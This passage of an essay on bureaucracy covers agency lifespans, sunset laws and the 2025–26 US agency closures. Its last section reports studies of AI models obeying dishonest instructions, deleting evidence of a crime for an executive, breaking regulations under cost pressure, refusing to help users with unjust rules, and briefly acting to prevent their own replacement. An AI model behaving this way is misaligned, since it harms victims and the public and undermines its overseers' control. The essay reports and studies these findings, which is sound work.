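Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and gave its remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. The Council on Economic Policy, founded in 1973, lasted a year before a new board absorbed it. American researchers use the official list in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Government Manual* (1996). It includes agencies that moved or changed their names as well as those that ended, so each researcher has to decide which of these events to count.

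The National Archives became part of another agency in 1949, with a new name and extra duties. Lewis counts it as a new agency, but Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues do not, because it kept its head, staff and building. Kuipers and colleagues explain that researchers interested in political control tend to count such changes, since a politician decided on them, while those interested in the organisation itself look for continuity. In the twelve studies they reviewed, the share of organisations that ended ranged from 37% to 75%.

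Their review also gives annual rates, calculated by dividing each share by the length of the study. The rate for Lewis is 1.2% a year. But an agency founded in 1990 could have closed in only seven of the years he covered. Dividing the number of endings by the total number of years agencies were open gives a rate about three times as high.

| Study | American agencies | What counted as an ending | Share that ended | Endings per 100 agency-years |
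|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | Open in 1923, followed to 1973 | Loss of a continuous organisational boundary | 15% | About 0.3 |
| Lewis | Founded 1946–1997 | Abolition, or a change of name, location and function together | 59% | 3.8 |
| Boin and colleagues, New Deal | Founded 1933–1936, followed to 2007 | Abolition, merger or split | 75% | 2.5 |
| Boin and colleagues, independent agencies | Open at some time in 1933–2011 | Abolition, merger, absorption or split | 52% | 1.5 |

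The New Deal agencies have the largest share of endings but not the highest annual rate, because researchers followed them for over seventy years. Different definitions of an ending explain only some of the remaining differences, since the studies also cover different kinds of agency. Of the 142 independent agencies, 74 ended, and only eight of those merged, passed into another agency or were replaced by a similar one. A stricter definition that excluded those eight would still count 46% of the agencies as ended.

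An agency's work can continue after the agency itself has ended. Suppose the minister decides to merge the employment office that handled the bricklayer's claim into the tax authority. A researcher may record this as a termination, but if the same clerk applies the same rule about twelve months of contributions, the bricklayer will get the same answer as before.

### Firms and constitutions

*The mortality of companies* (West, Bettencourt and Daepp, 2015) examined more than 25,000 publicly listed North American companies between 1950 and 2009. About half disappeared within a decade, whatever their line of business. The hazard rate hardly changed with age, so a company that had been listed for forty years was about as likely to disappear in the following year as one listed for five. By contrast, Downs expected the rate for agencies to fall steadily with age, and in the American data it peaked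 early. But most companies exist for some time before they are listed, so the data leave out many of their riskiest years.

For comparison, half of a group of agencies would end within about 18 years at a constant rate of 3.8 endings per hundred agency-years, and within about 46 years at a rate of 1.5. Agencies seem to outlast listed companies, but the comparison is shaky. In the company data, a firm counts as dead once it stops reporting sales, even if another firm has bought it and kept its factories running. Glor (2013) compared death rates across 21 studies of organisations and found the highest average in the public sector, specifically the American federal government, with private firms second.

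Company lifetimes have also shortened. Carrier Management (2018) reports on research by Rene Bakker and Matthew Josefy covering nearly 32,000 American listed companies. Those that went public in the 1960s had a 50% chance of lasting twenty years, but by the 1990s the chance had fallen to 20%. A single average for the whole period would not show this decline.

National constitutions do not last especially long either. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), put their average life since 1789 at about 19 years. This figure too depends on definitions, because a country can amend its constitution almost beyond recognition without replacing it, or adopt a new one that keeps most of the old text. A new constitution may also leave the ministries and their staff in place. Weber similarly argued that new rulers take over the existing apparatus.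 To test whether ministries survive in this way, researchers would need to follow the same ones through changes of constitution.

### Closure and control

Lifespans bear most directly on one of the five claims about the iron cage, that the governed cannot replace an institution. Governments evidently can close agencies, and they did so regularly in these records, all of which end before the American closures of 2025 and 2026. But presidents, ministers and legislators made the decisions. Voters had some influence in the United States, where a change of party raised the risk of closure, although few people choose a president because of a single agency. And if a closed agency's work passes to a successor, the public may still be subject to the same rules.

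Few researchers have recorded when an agency's purpose ended, so they can't yet use lifespans to test whether agencies outlast their purpose. Boin and colleagues mention the Federal Helium Reserve, which the government created in the 1920s to supply airships. Congress did not vote to end it until the 1990s, decades after its original purpose had ended, though it may have served another in the meantime.

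Lifespans are even less informative about officials' own interests and the constraints on officials. An agency might look after its staff for ten years and then close, or last a century because its clerks do useful work. British ministers tended to close their predecessors' agencies, which is slight, indirect evidence against the claim that a bureaucracy works for whoever controls the top. They would have had less reason to do so if officials simply served each new master. But the ministers may have wanted to make their mark rather than get rid of disobedient staff.

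Even an agency that could close can ignore the public for as long as it exists. An office with a 4% chance of closing each year has about a two-in-three chance of lasting another ten years, and in that time it could wrongly refuse many claims. The threat of closure may do little to correct such errors, particularly if ministers ignore performance.

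## What happens when governments try to close or shrink agencies

Weber wrote that once a society has fully bureaucratised its administration, the resulting system of rule is "practically indestructible". He meant the system as a whole, which can survive the closure of any number of agencies. But two of his reasons should also make a single large agency hard to close: officials share an interest in keeping their posts, and chaos follows when their work stops. Attempts to close agencies test these reasons more directly than agencies' lifespans do, because the records show who tried to end an agency and what prevented them or made it difficult.

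### Agencies that lapse unless lawmakers renew them

A sunset law sets a date on which an agency ends unless the legislature renews it. Colorado enacted the first in 1976, and by 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*, 36 American states had some version.

Normally an agency's opponents have to pass a bill to close it, while its supporters need only block that bill. Under a sunset law, the agency closes unless the legislature renews it, so its supporters are the ones who have to pass a bill. *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* adds that a review gives critics a chance to raise complaints that lobbyists could otherwise block in committee.

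A Texas sunset review begins with the agency's report on its own problems. As the Texas Sunset Commission's *What does "Sunset" mean?* explains, the commission's staff then invite comments from the public and interest groups, interview officials and policymakers, and study performance reports and the practice of other states. The staff publish their recommendations, which may be changes to the law or instructions to the agency's managers, for the commission to consider. The legislature makes the final decision. In Colorado, an agency that the legislature does not renew gets a year to wind up its work.

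Between 1976 and 1989, states ended about 13% of the agencies they reviewed under sunset laws. Texas closed a similar share, a couple of dozen mostly minor bodies, many of them in the early years. If a typical agency came up for review once a decade, 13% would be about 1.3 closures per hundred agency-years, well below the rate for the federal agencies that Lewis studied. The comparison is rough because states also closed agencies by other means. Pierson argues that political arrangements last partly because the rules favour the status quo. Sunset laws took that advantage away, but about seven in eight of the reviewed agencies still survived. Most must have had enough support to win a vote, whether because they were useful or had good lobbyists.

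Lobbyists did not always win. According to papers in the files of the Alaska Legislature, Florida ended its Public Service Commission's power to regulate trucking in 1980 by letting the relevant laws expire. The regulated companies wanted to keep the regulation, and the Florida Trucking Association vigorously opposed the change. The commission stayed open and lost only this power.

The same files contain an evaluation based on a questionnaire completed by all 35 states that then had sunset laws, along with case studies of Florida and Texas. It concluded that the laws were largely achieving their goal of making government work better, though with problems. This is fairly weak evidence, since the states were describing their own laws, and "working better" is a much looser standard than closing unneeded agencies.

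Several states later repealed or weakened their sunset laws. Critics usually complained that reviews took a lot of time and money and seldom closed an important agency. The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* records one state that ended automatic termination in 1992, so its legislature must again pass a bill to close an agency. However, a review can be useful even if it does not close an agency. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes the reviews as a bargaining tool that legislatures use to limit the executive's influence over state boards. Weber similarly thought that a parliament's right of inquiry would usually work as a threat.

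### Last-minute spending in Norway

Kaufman argued that agencies threatened with termination have strong incentives to react. Askim, Blom-Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *How Government Agencies React to Termination Threats*, tested this on Norwegian municipalities during a national reform that merged many of them. They found that threatened municipalities went on a last-minute flurry of spending, known as "hoarding".

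A council that expects to merge has an incentive to build a swimming pool while it still controls its own budget, because taxpayers in the neighbouring towns will later help pay for it. But the pool benefits local residents at least as much as the council's staff, so such spending doesn't show that officials were pursuing their own interests. Many residents also opposed the mergers. News in English's *Small towns want to stay that way* describes a wave of local referendums in which voters firmly rejected the plans.

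The reform went ahead despite the spending and the votes. *Consequences of Forced Municipal Mergers* reports that 47 merged municipalities began work in 2020, and that the state created ten of them against the will of at least one of the councils involved. Where residents had also voted no, the national government overrode both a council and the people it served.

### The end of USAID

The second Trump administration has made far more abrupt attempts since January 2025. Its first large target was the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which was over sixty years old and had been the world's largest humanitarian donor. An executive order paused new foreign aid commitments and payments and gave officials 90 days to decide which programmes to keep. Within weeks, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), began dismantling the agency. According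 to IBTimes UK's *'Hundreds of Thousands of Deaths'*, one tracker found that the freeze stopped over four-fifths of US-funded global health and development work in early 2025. The staff lost their jobs, and by July 2025 the State Department had taken over the remaining programmes.

USAID's closure is strong evidence against the idea that a large, old agency is almost impossible to close. It also exposes a gap in Weber's reasoning. He was right that suddenly stopping specialists' work causes chaos. Bill Gates, whose foundation funds similar programmes, said the dismissals blocked deliveries of HIV medicines. But the chaos did little to protect USAID, because most of the people who suffered from it lived abroad and could not vote in American elections. Dependence on an agency protects it only if the people who depend on it, or someone who cares about them, can influence the decision to close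 it.

Nobody knows how many people have died as a result. The State Department has repeatedly insisted that no one has, and Musk put the number at zero. *What to know about USAID and the deadly impacts* reports deaths that AP journalists linked to the cuts, including those of children in Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia who died after cuts to food and nutrition programmes. These cases contradict the figure of zero but give little indication of the total.

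Researchers have used models to estimate how many deaths the USAID cuts caused. Kenny and Sandefur's *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts* (2025) uses government financial data. It estimates perhaps 500,000 to 1,000,000 lives lost based on money paid out, and a potential loss of 670,000 to 1,600,000 based on money legally committed. A study in *The Lancet*, summarised in the UCLA Fielding School of Public Health's *Research finds more than 14 million preventable deaths*, projected more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if the cuts last. Hindustan Times' *How many people are dying as a result of USAID's demise?* (2026) judges the toll to be lower than academics imagine but higher than Musk will admit. Estimates that infer deaths from lost spending will be too high if other donors fill the gap or if officials kept the most effective programmes. Better counts may never exist, partly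 because many health workers who recorded deaths also lost their jobs in the cuts.

The State Department defends the new arrangements as more efficient. It increasingly gives health aid directly to foreign governments instead of charities, in exchange for concessions such as access to a country's health data. Some of those countries have objected on privacy grounds.

### The Education Department's work changes hands

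President Trump had campaigned on closing the Education Department, but only Congress can abolish it. In March 2025 the department announced it would cut about half its workforce, and Trump ordered the education secretary, Linda McMahon, to facilitate its closure as far as the law allowed. McMahon then signed agreements under which other departments took over much of its work. Klein's *Democrats Will Control Congress. What Educators Can Expect* (2026) reports that the Labor Department now runs Title I, the main grant programme for disadvantaged pupils, while Health and Human Services handles special education and the Justice Department enforces civil rights in schools. According to ABC News' *Trump ramps up Education Department's dismantling with changes on special education* (2026), the Education Department kept the tasks that the law explicitly assigns to it, such as final decisions in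 civil rights cases.

Many officials kept their jobs but moved to different buildings. When special education staff moved to Health and Human Services in September 2026, their leaders told them that they remained Education Department employees with the same responsibilities. The department lends them out in renewable 120-day blocks. NPR's *The Education Dept. hasn't been dismantled. It's become more inefficient, staff say* (2026), the source of these details, relies largely on interviews with five employees who asked not to be named for fear of reprisals. These employees were unhappy and may not speak for the rest, but some of the problems they described affected people outside the department. After career-training grants moved to the Labor Department's payment system, several states received their money months late, though the next round arrived on time. The department replied that the system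 had processed more than 7,200 payments, worth $1.93 billion, in a little under a year.

According to the employees, the department also tried twice to send Title I and other large grants through the Labor system. Both times it gave up after states complained of technical problems and untrained staff. Because the states are organised and receive billions of dollars, they won a delay that the staff could not have won alone.

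The most detailed official figures concern the department's civil rights office, which handles complaints of discrimination in schools and universities. GAO's *Department of Education Office for Civil Rights*, a January 2026 report by the congressional watchdog, found that 299 of the office's roughly 575 staff received layoff notices in March 2025, and that the department closed seven of its twelve regional branches. Courts then blocked the dismissals, so the department paid the staff not to work, which cost $28.5 million to $38 million by December. Higher courts lifted those orders, but the department still withdrew the notices in January 2026. It could not show GAO a documented estimate of what the layoffs would save.

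Between March and September 2025, the office received 9,269 complaints and resolved 7,072, about 90% of them by dismissal. Dismissals were already common before the layoffs. An earlier GAO report on school bullying gave dismissal rates of 49% for 2010–11 and 81% for 2019–20, so the layoffs may explain only part of the difference. The office can dismiss a complaint on more than fifteen grounds, including that another agency is handling the case. Officials told GAO that the office had kept up with its work without the missing staff, but its caseload grew by about 98 cases a week that summer.

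Court victories often came too late to restore what the cuts had stopped. In February 2025 the department cancelled about $600 million in grants for teacher training, and the Supreme Court let the cuts stand while the case continued. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled the policy unlawful but did not restore the money, because claims for it belong in a different court, according to AP's *Judge strikes down Trump policy that cut millions in teacher-training money*. By then the training programmes had been without most of their federal funding for well over a year. Education Week's *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* (2026) counts more than 100 lawsuits against the administration's actions on education.

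### A consumer bureau that the courts kept open

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the 2008 financial crash to police lenders, credit card companies and debt collectors. The bureau has returned more than $21 billion to consumers, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Bureau Funded* (2026). Trump and other officials call it a politicised burden on business and want to abolish it. In early 2025 its new acting director, Russell Vought, halted most of its work and tried to dismiss about 90% of the staff.

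The staff's union sued, and a district judge, Amy Berman Jackson, blocked the mass dismissals. She found that the administration likely had no authority to effectively eliminate an agency that Congress had required to exist. A divided three-judge appeals panel overturned her order, but the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case. The administration then proposed smaller cuts that would keep 556 employees from a workforce that had once numbered 1,723 and had already fallen to 1,174, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back To District Court*. In June 2026 the appeals court refused to let these cuts begin immediately and returned the case to Jackson. The next month, the bureau and the union agreed to suspend the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director, according to Berry (2026) in *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*.

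The administration also tried to cut off the bureau's funding. The CFPB draws its money from the "combined earnings" of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, rather than from an annual vote in Congress. In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) decided that "earnings" meant profits after interest costs. The Federal Reserve was then making a loss, so Vought concluded that there was nothing to request. Three judges in turn ruled that the word meant revenue before expenses, according to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*. The latest ruling, in September 2026, held that the acting director has a duty to request what the bureau needs.

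The bureau thus kept its legal existence, funding and most of its remaining staff, but did far less of its former work. It reported to Congress that it took one new public enforcement action in the year to June 2026, according to a summary in National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift*. In the same period it closed about 40% of its pending investigations and terminated 16 final orders against companies, most of which had already paid the compensation they owed. The bureau says it now concentrates on fraud with identifiable victims and measurable losses. Its leaders also ordered regional staff to move to Washington. About 200 left their jobs before the bureau dropped the plan, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Won't Force Employees to Move to D.C., The American Banker Reports*.

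Judges can forbid a dismissal or order a funding request much more easily than they can make a reluctant director investigate a bank. Other government bodies and private lawyers may do some of that work instead. The law firm Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026) notes that both are stepping in, and that the District of Columbia's bar association offers a course on bringing the cases the bureau has abandoned.

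The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had more specific legal protection. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress barred FEMA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, from substantially reducing the agency's functions. The department nevertheless directed FEMA to plan for a 50% cut in staff. A judge ruled the plan unlawful in September 2026 and wrote that the number seemed "pulled from thin air". The Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts* (2026) reports that FEMA never carried out the full cut and has rehired some of the staff it dismissed, but that thousands had already left.

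### Whose control the closures restored

These events fit Weber's remark that only the people at the very top can start or stop the administrative machine. Many staff obeyed, resigned or sued through their unions, and few seem to have had any way to stop the process from inside. The new leaders found it easier to stop work than to reorganise it. They froze most of USAID's programmes within weeks, whereas the Labor Department's system was still not ready for Title I payments in autumn 2026. The events therefore support the claim that a bureaucracy works for whoever is at the top, but mainly when those leaders want it to do less.

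Closing or shrinking an agency may not give the public more control over government. Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* distinguishes two groups of reformers who both wanted a more responsive government. People around DOGE assumed that officials should answer mainly to those at the top, and some hoped AI would carry out orders that officials resisted. The other group wanted to give officials more freedom to respond to the public.

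People who say the cuts restore elected control have a serious argument. Voters chose a president who had promised to close the Education Department, and if permanent staff could defeat that promise, the election would have meant little. In the CFPB case, government lawyers argued that political leaders may order even sweeping layoffs unless Congress has fixed staffing levels, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Hears En Banc Argument*. Weber also wanted politicians rather than officials to set an agency's direction.

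But voters elect Congress too, and the agencies' duties come from laws that Congress passed and has not repealed. The union's lawyer argued that a president may not use layoffs and stop-work orders to do what only Congress can do by legislation. The people affected include parents whose schools ignore a child's disability and borrowers whose lenders add illegal fees. The law gave them somewhere to complain, and the cuts weakened that protection without Congress voting to remove it.

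The appeals court has not yet decided how far a president may go. On the evidence so far, the second argument is stronger where an agency's leaders refused to carry out a duty Congress had imposed, as in the dispute over the CFPB's funding. The first is stronger where the law leaves staffing and organisation to the executive. In both cases, power moved from officials to the president, and the people who use the agencies gained no new way to steer them.

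The midterm elections of November 2026 showed how hard it is for voters to reverse such changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress and want to return the Education Department's programmes, but Trump can veto their bills. They may attach conditions to spending laws, though Senator Chris Van Hollen concedes in ABC News' *Democrats plan to use new power to rein in Trump's education agenda* (2026) that it is "a little harder to try to rebuild an entity" that way. Mike Petrilli, who heads an education think tank, expects the administration to delay any return that Congress orders and doubts that the programmes will come back unless a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028. Education was not a driving issue in the election, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's education agenda will meet headwinds in next Congress* (2026), so the result was not a clear instruction to rebuild the department,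 and Trump could veto the bills even if it had been. Meanwhile, states and staff are learning to use the other departments' systems, which will make a return increasingly difficult.

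## Controlled experiments with people and with AI systems

An agency may survive an attempt to close it because of the law, its clients or the habits of its staff, and nobody can rerun the events with one of these removed. Experimenters can run such comparisons on a small scale. Since the 1960s they have started artificial traditions in the laboratory and replaced the group's members one by one to see whether the tradition outlasts them. More recently, researchers have given people and AI systems the same instructions to act dishonestly and compared how often each obeyed.

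### A tradition about a point of light

A stationary point of light in a completely dark room appears to move. People cannot check their estimates of this illusory movement, so they rely heavily on what others in the room say. In 1961 the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used the illusion to start a false tradition. In the version with the most planted participants, three plants and one genuine participant called out their estimates. The plants said 15 or 16 inches, whereas people judging without plants averaged about 4. After each round of estimates, called a generation, a newcomer replaced one plant. Once the plants were gone, newcomers kept replacing the older members.

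The exaggeration survived for several generations after the last plant had left, so newcomers were learning it from people who had no reason to mislead them. But it kept shrinking, because each newcomer's estimates were a little lower than the older members'. According to MacNeil and Sherif (1976), in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, Jacobs and Campbell had thought their strongest conditions might produce a tradition that lasted without weakening. Instead, estimates fell sharply towards the natural level in every condition with plants, and the number of plants made little clear difference.

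MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the tradition had failed because it was so implausible. Without plants, people's estimates vary by several inches, but the earlier plants had kept theirs within a single inch. In MacNeil and Sherif's own experiment, the plants' estimates covered a more natural range, either 9 to 15 inches (a moderate exaggeration) or 15 to 21 inches (an extreme one). Groups without plants mostly gave estimates between 2 and 8 inches.

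The participants were male high-school students who did not know one another. In each generation, the four members of a group made 30 estimates each, then took a five-minute break during which one member left and a newcomer joined. The last planted member left after three generations, and the researchers followed each group for eight more. They ran only two groups per condition. The design implies 11 genuine participants per group, or 66 in all.

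| Generation after the last plant left | Newcomer's estimates within the plants' range, moderate | Newcomer's estimates within the plants' range, extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 55% |
| 2 | 82% | 23% |
| 4 | 70% | 5% |
| 6 | 29% | 0% |
| 8 | 25% | 0% |

If the longest-serving member left each time, then by the fourth of these generations no member had ever heard a plant give an estimate. The moderate tradition was still strong at that point, and the extreme one had nearly disappeared. By the eighth generation, the median estimate was 7.5 inches in the moderate groups, 6 in the extreme groups and 4.5 in the groups without plants. These differences were no longer statistically significant, but with so few groups, that is weak evidence that the influence had disappeared entirely.

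A tradition can thus outlive everyone who learned it from its founders, but this one faded as newcomers adjusted it. MacNeil and Sherif also describe a 1971 experiment in which Karl Weick and David Gilfillan tested whether people keep a tradition that makes their work harder. Groups of three had to name numbers that added up to a target, without talking to one another. At least 25 procedures would work, and the experimenters taught each group either an easy or a difficult one. Groups with a difficult procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups with an easy procedure kept it for all 11 generations, although others would have been just as easy.

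Keeping the easy procedure did no harm, just as it does no harm to keep driving on the left. The groups that dropped a difficult procedure had been doing the extra work themselves. In an employment office, by contrast, the claimants may do most of the extra work a complicated form creates, so the clerks have less reason to simplify it.

### When the judgement comes from an office

In these experiments, the tradition came from other participants without any official standing. Zucker (1977), in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, kept the judgement the same but varied whether it came from an ordinary person, a member of an organisation or the holder of an office in that organisation. The more institutionalised the source was, the more participants passed the judgement on to newcomers, maintained it and resisted attempts to change it.

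This experiment is closer to Weber's subject than the others, because the description of the setting was enough to make an arbitrary judgement last longer. The participants had no salaries or pensions to protect, and they had not had the long training in rules that Merton thought made officials rigid. In a later review, *Institutional Theories of Organization* (1987), Zucker argues that people keep up institutional practices without needing further justification. Punishment can even weaken such a practice, because it implies that an attractive alternative exists. This stability saves people from working out a method each time, but it does harm when they no longer notice that a better one is available.

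The review also lists rival explanations for such results, including that participants may believe the office-holder has better information. This is hard to rule out when nobody can see the right answer, since a sensible person might well defer to someone with an official role. People defer less when they can check the answer themselves. In Solomon Asch's experiments, cited by MacNeil and Sherif, participants compared the lengths of lines while everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer, and only about 37% of the participants' judgements showed the group's influence. Officials make both kinds of judgement. A clerk can look up how many months the bricklayer contributed, but can't as easily tell whether the bricklayer has searched hard enough for work.

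A laboratory generation lasts minutes, while an official may serve for decades, and participants' livelihoods don't depend on how they judge a point of light. The direction in which this biases the results is unclear, since higher stakes give people more reason to correct a bad practice, but a career may give them more reason to keep it. MacNeil and Sherif give an example from the US Army, where enlisted men before the Second World War addressed officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). Career soldiers taught the custom to new conscripts with some success, but a year into the war it had almost disappeared. The army had taken in a large number of newcomers, many of whom could hope to become officers themselves. Customs would come under much less pressure in an office that replaces two clerks a year.

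### Dishonest instructions

Nobody in these experiments had to obey an order. But two claims about the iron cage depend on what subordinates do when a superior asks for something wrong. The claims are that an institution constrains its own officials and that it works for whoever controls its top positions. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and AI systems act in this position. The task was to report ten die rolls, and each point paid one cent. The rolls totalled 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

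In the main comparison, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for an AI agent. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and could earn money by following the instructions. Both kinds of agent nearly always complied when asked to be honest. When asked to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79%.

In a second experiment, agents declared earnings that were subject to a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. The AI systems carried out about 60% of the instructions to cheat fully by declaring nothing. Across the two experiments, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of fully dishonest instructions. The gap remained when the researchers gave machines some die-roll instructions meant for people, and gave people some meant for machines, so it was not caused by people writing differently for machines.

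They then tried three warnings on the AI systems: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and, the strongest, a prohibition on misreporting. They put each warning either in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's message. In the die experiment, GPT-4 usually stopped cheating after any of the warnings. The other three models usually went on cheating unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's message. An AI company could insert such a prohibition automatically, but it would have to foresee each kind of cheating. Warnings worked better in the tax experiment, where most of those in the user's message made every model except Llama mainly honest.

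The way people gave instructions also affected what they asked for. In separate experiments, about 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they had to write explicit rules for a machine. Only about 15% chose full accuracy when they could instead turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them profit from cheating without spelling it out. A human subordinate who receives a vague order can ask what it means, which may force the superior to be explicit.

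This result does not show that officials refuse most improper orders, because the human agents were strangers working online who had little to lose by refusing, whereas a clerk who refuses may lose a promotion. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, many people gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to continue. *PAVE* (2026) reports that language models playing Milgram's participants reproduced the pattern. The gap between people and AI systems could therefore be narrower in an office than it was online, but it could be wider where officials have strong professional standards or could go to prison for obeying.

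### Newer models under company orders

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, January 2026) tested 16 models in a simulated crime. Each model monitored staff messages at a fictional bank, with instructions to protect profits and obey the chief executive. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, had gone to meet the chief executive in the basement, and was trapped there and bleeding. The chief executive then asked the model to delete the employee's messages.

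The models deleted messages in 105 of the 160 runs. Seven models deleted them in all ten of their runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did, and only GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had followed almost every instruction to cheat at dice, so a model's obedience in trivial matters is a poor guide to its behaviour in grave ones. The test is limited because it used a single, rather theatrical story, some models may have recognised it as a test, and no people took part for comparison.

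*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) used a more ordinary situation, in which twelve models acted as a company's purchasing agent and had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, but the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and delivered later. The researchers ran each situation 25 times. When they stated plainly in the system prompt that state regulation required certified suppliers, ten models chose one every time, and the least compliant model did so 83% of the time.

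Some models followed the rule less often when the prompt described how weakly the state enforced it. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48% when the prompt said that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Five models stayed at 100%. The fine equalled the amount the company would save by using the cheapest supplier, so breaking the rule saved money on average unless an audit was certain. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated the fine as a price.

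Pressure from inside the company had larger effects. Under a board policy that put cost first, five models chose a certified supplier 4% of the time or less, whatever the fine. When a user mentioned an urgent deadline and the fine was small, no model chose one more than 9% of the time. Okamoto and colleagues then added an instruction to follow all laws regardless of what a user asked. Under the same deadline, this restored Qwen 3.5 Flash to 100%, but no other model rose above 45%.

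These results probably make the models look less compliant than they were. The figures for board policy and deadlines come from prompts that mentioned the state had enacted a regulation but did not command anyone to follow it. A human buyer might also have treated that as background. The reported overall compliance of 43.5% to 89.5%, depending on the model, includes runs in which the prompt said that certification was not mandatory. The results with the plain command are better evidence, and they show that most models follow a clear rule until something in their instructions gives them a reason not to.

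A supervisor might still catch many of the violations. In 96% of 6,743 cases, the agent mentioned the regulation in its stated reasons. Agents that had broken the rule also often corrected themselves when the user asked them to double-check. But someone has to read the reasons or ask the agent to check, and a manager who wanted the saving would have little reason to do either.

Models that give way to a company may be strict with members of the public. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, 2026) asked 18 model configurations for help getting round rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or had justified exceptions. The models routinely refused. They engaged with the reason against the rule in 57.5% of cases, but this did not lead them to help. A system might likewise recognise that the contributions rule is unfair to the bricklayer, who is a week short, and still decline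 to help him get round it. Some caution is reasonable because a model cannot easily check a user's story, whereas a human clerk could telephone the former employer.

Developers replace their models within months, so these percentages will soon be out of date. Newer models do not always refuse more often. GPT-5.2 refused the order that GPT-4.1 carried out ten times out of ten, but in the die experiment GPT-4 was the oldest model and the easiest to restrain. Employers can also choose their model and may prefer an obedient one, which matters for the argument that officials' refusals limit a ruler's power.

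### Elites among AI agents

Researchers can test Michels's iron law on groups of AI agents in which no member starts out richer, better educated or more ambitious than the others. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, studied groups of 8 to 512 agents that worked together on coding, planning and other tasks. Every agent in a group had the same model, prompt and tools.

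The work was still unequal, and more so in larger groups. At the largest sizes, the most active tenth of the participating agents did about a third of it. Venkatesh and Cui trace this to a process like the one in Arthur's model of competing technologies. Once several agents had responded to a piece of reasoning, others became more likely to build on it, so the agents who contributed early stayed at the centre. The effect was stronger when every agent could communicate with every other, or when all messages passed through one hub, than when agents formed a chain or a tree. A system's designer therefore partly decides how unequal the work will be by choosing how the agents communicate.

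"Elite" is misleading here because it refers only to an agent's share of the work. The administrators in the wiki study could block people, but the busiest agents had no power to exclude or overrule the others, so they may be more like overworked clerks than Michels's party leaders.

*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring authority. Ji and colleagues simulated a village of 18 agents for 30 rounds, with two clans of six agents each and six agents without relatives. The agents proposed how others should divide their labour, but no agent had to accept a proposal. They measured an agent's authority by how often others adopted its proposals. Authority remained unequal throughout, and agents that made more proposals had more authority.

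Much of this depended on how the researchers had built the agents. Each had extra components for reacting emotionally to others, judging them morally and tracking how close they were. When the researchers removed these components, average authority fell by 70% in simulations with two models and by 39% with a third, but the agents still specialised in particular kinds of work about as much as before. Agents built on these models therefore seem to divide labour fairly easily, but to need more help from their design to form leaders and followers.

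Two details weaken the evidence on authority. A lower average means that agents followed one another's proposals less, but not necessarily that influence became more equal. The published results also give identical figures for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini on several measures, which may be a copying error. If so, fewer models support the finding than it seems. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their village had no punishments or formal means of settling conflicts, and that the models may have learned such patterns from their training data.

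In other experiments, the researchers supplied the institutions. *PAVE* describes one in which groups of GPT-4 agents shared a limited resource, and groups that elected a leader did better and survived longer than those without one. In another, agents could join an institution that punished free-riders or one that did not. GPT-4o agents chose the one with punishment and cooperated, while models trained to reason at length chose the one without it and exploited the lack of enforcement. Agents' behavior can therefore depend as much on the model as on the rules.

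Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that no existing system is yet a society of AI agents. They say such a society needs common rules, real autonomy, agents that pursue their own objectives, and a large population whose members interact over a long time. The lack of separate objectives is the biggest obstacle to testing Michels's law. Agents working on the same coding task have no interests that could diverge, so an experiment with them can show that a few become central but not that those few start to serve themselves. In other tests, some models have acted to prevent their own replacement, but this does not show that leading agents in a group would put their position above the group's task. To test that, researchers would have to give agents different goals, make leadership worth keeping, and run the group long enough for its leaders to have the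 chance to use their position against the others.

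## Automated administration and the people it decides about

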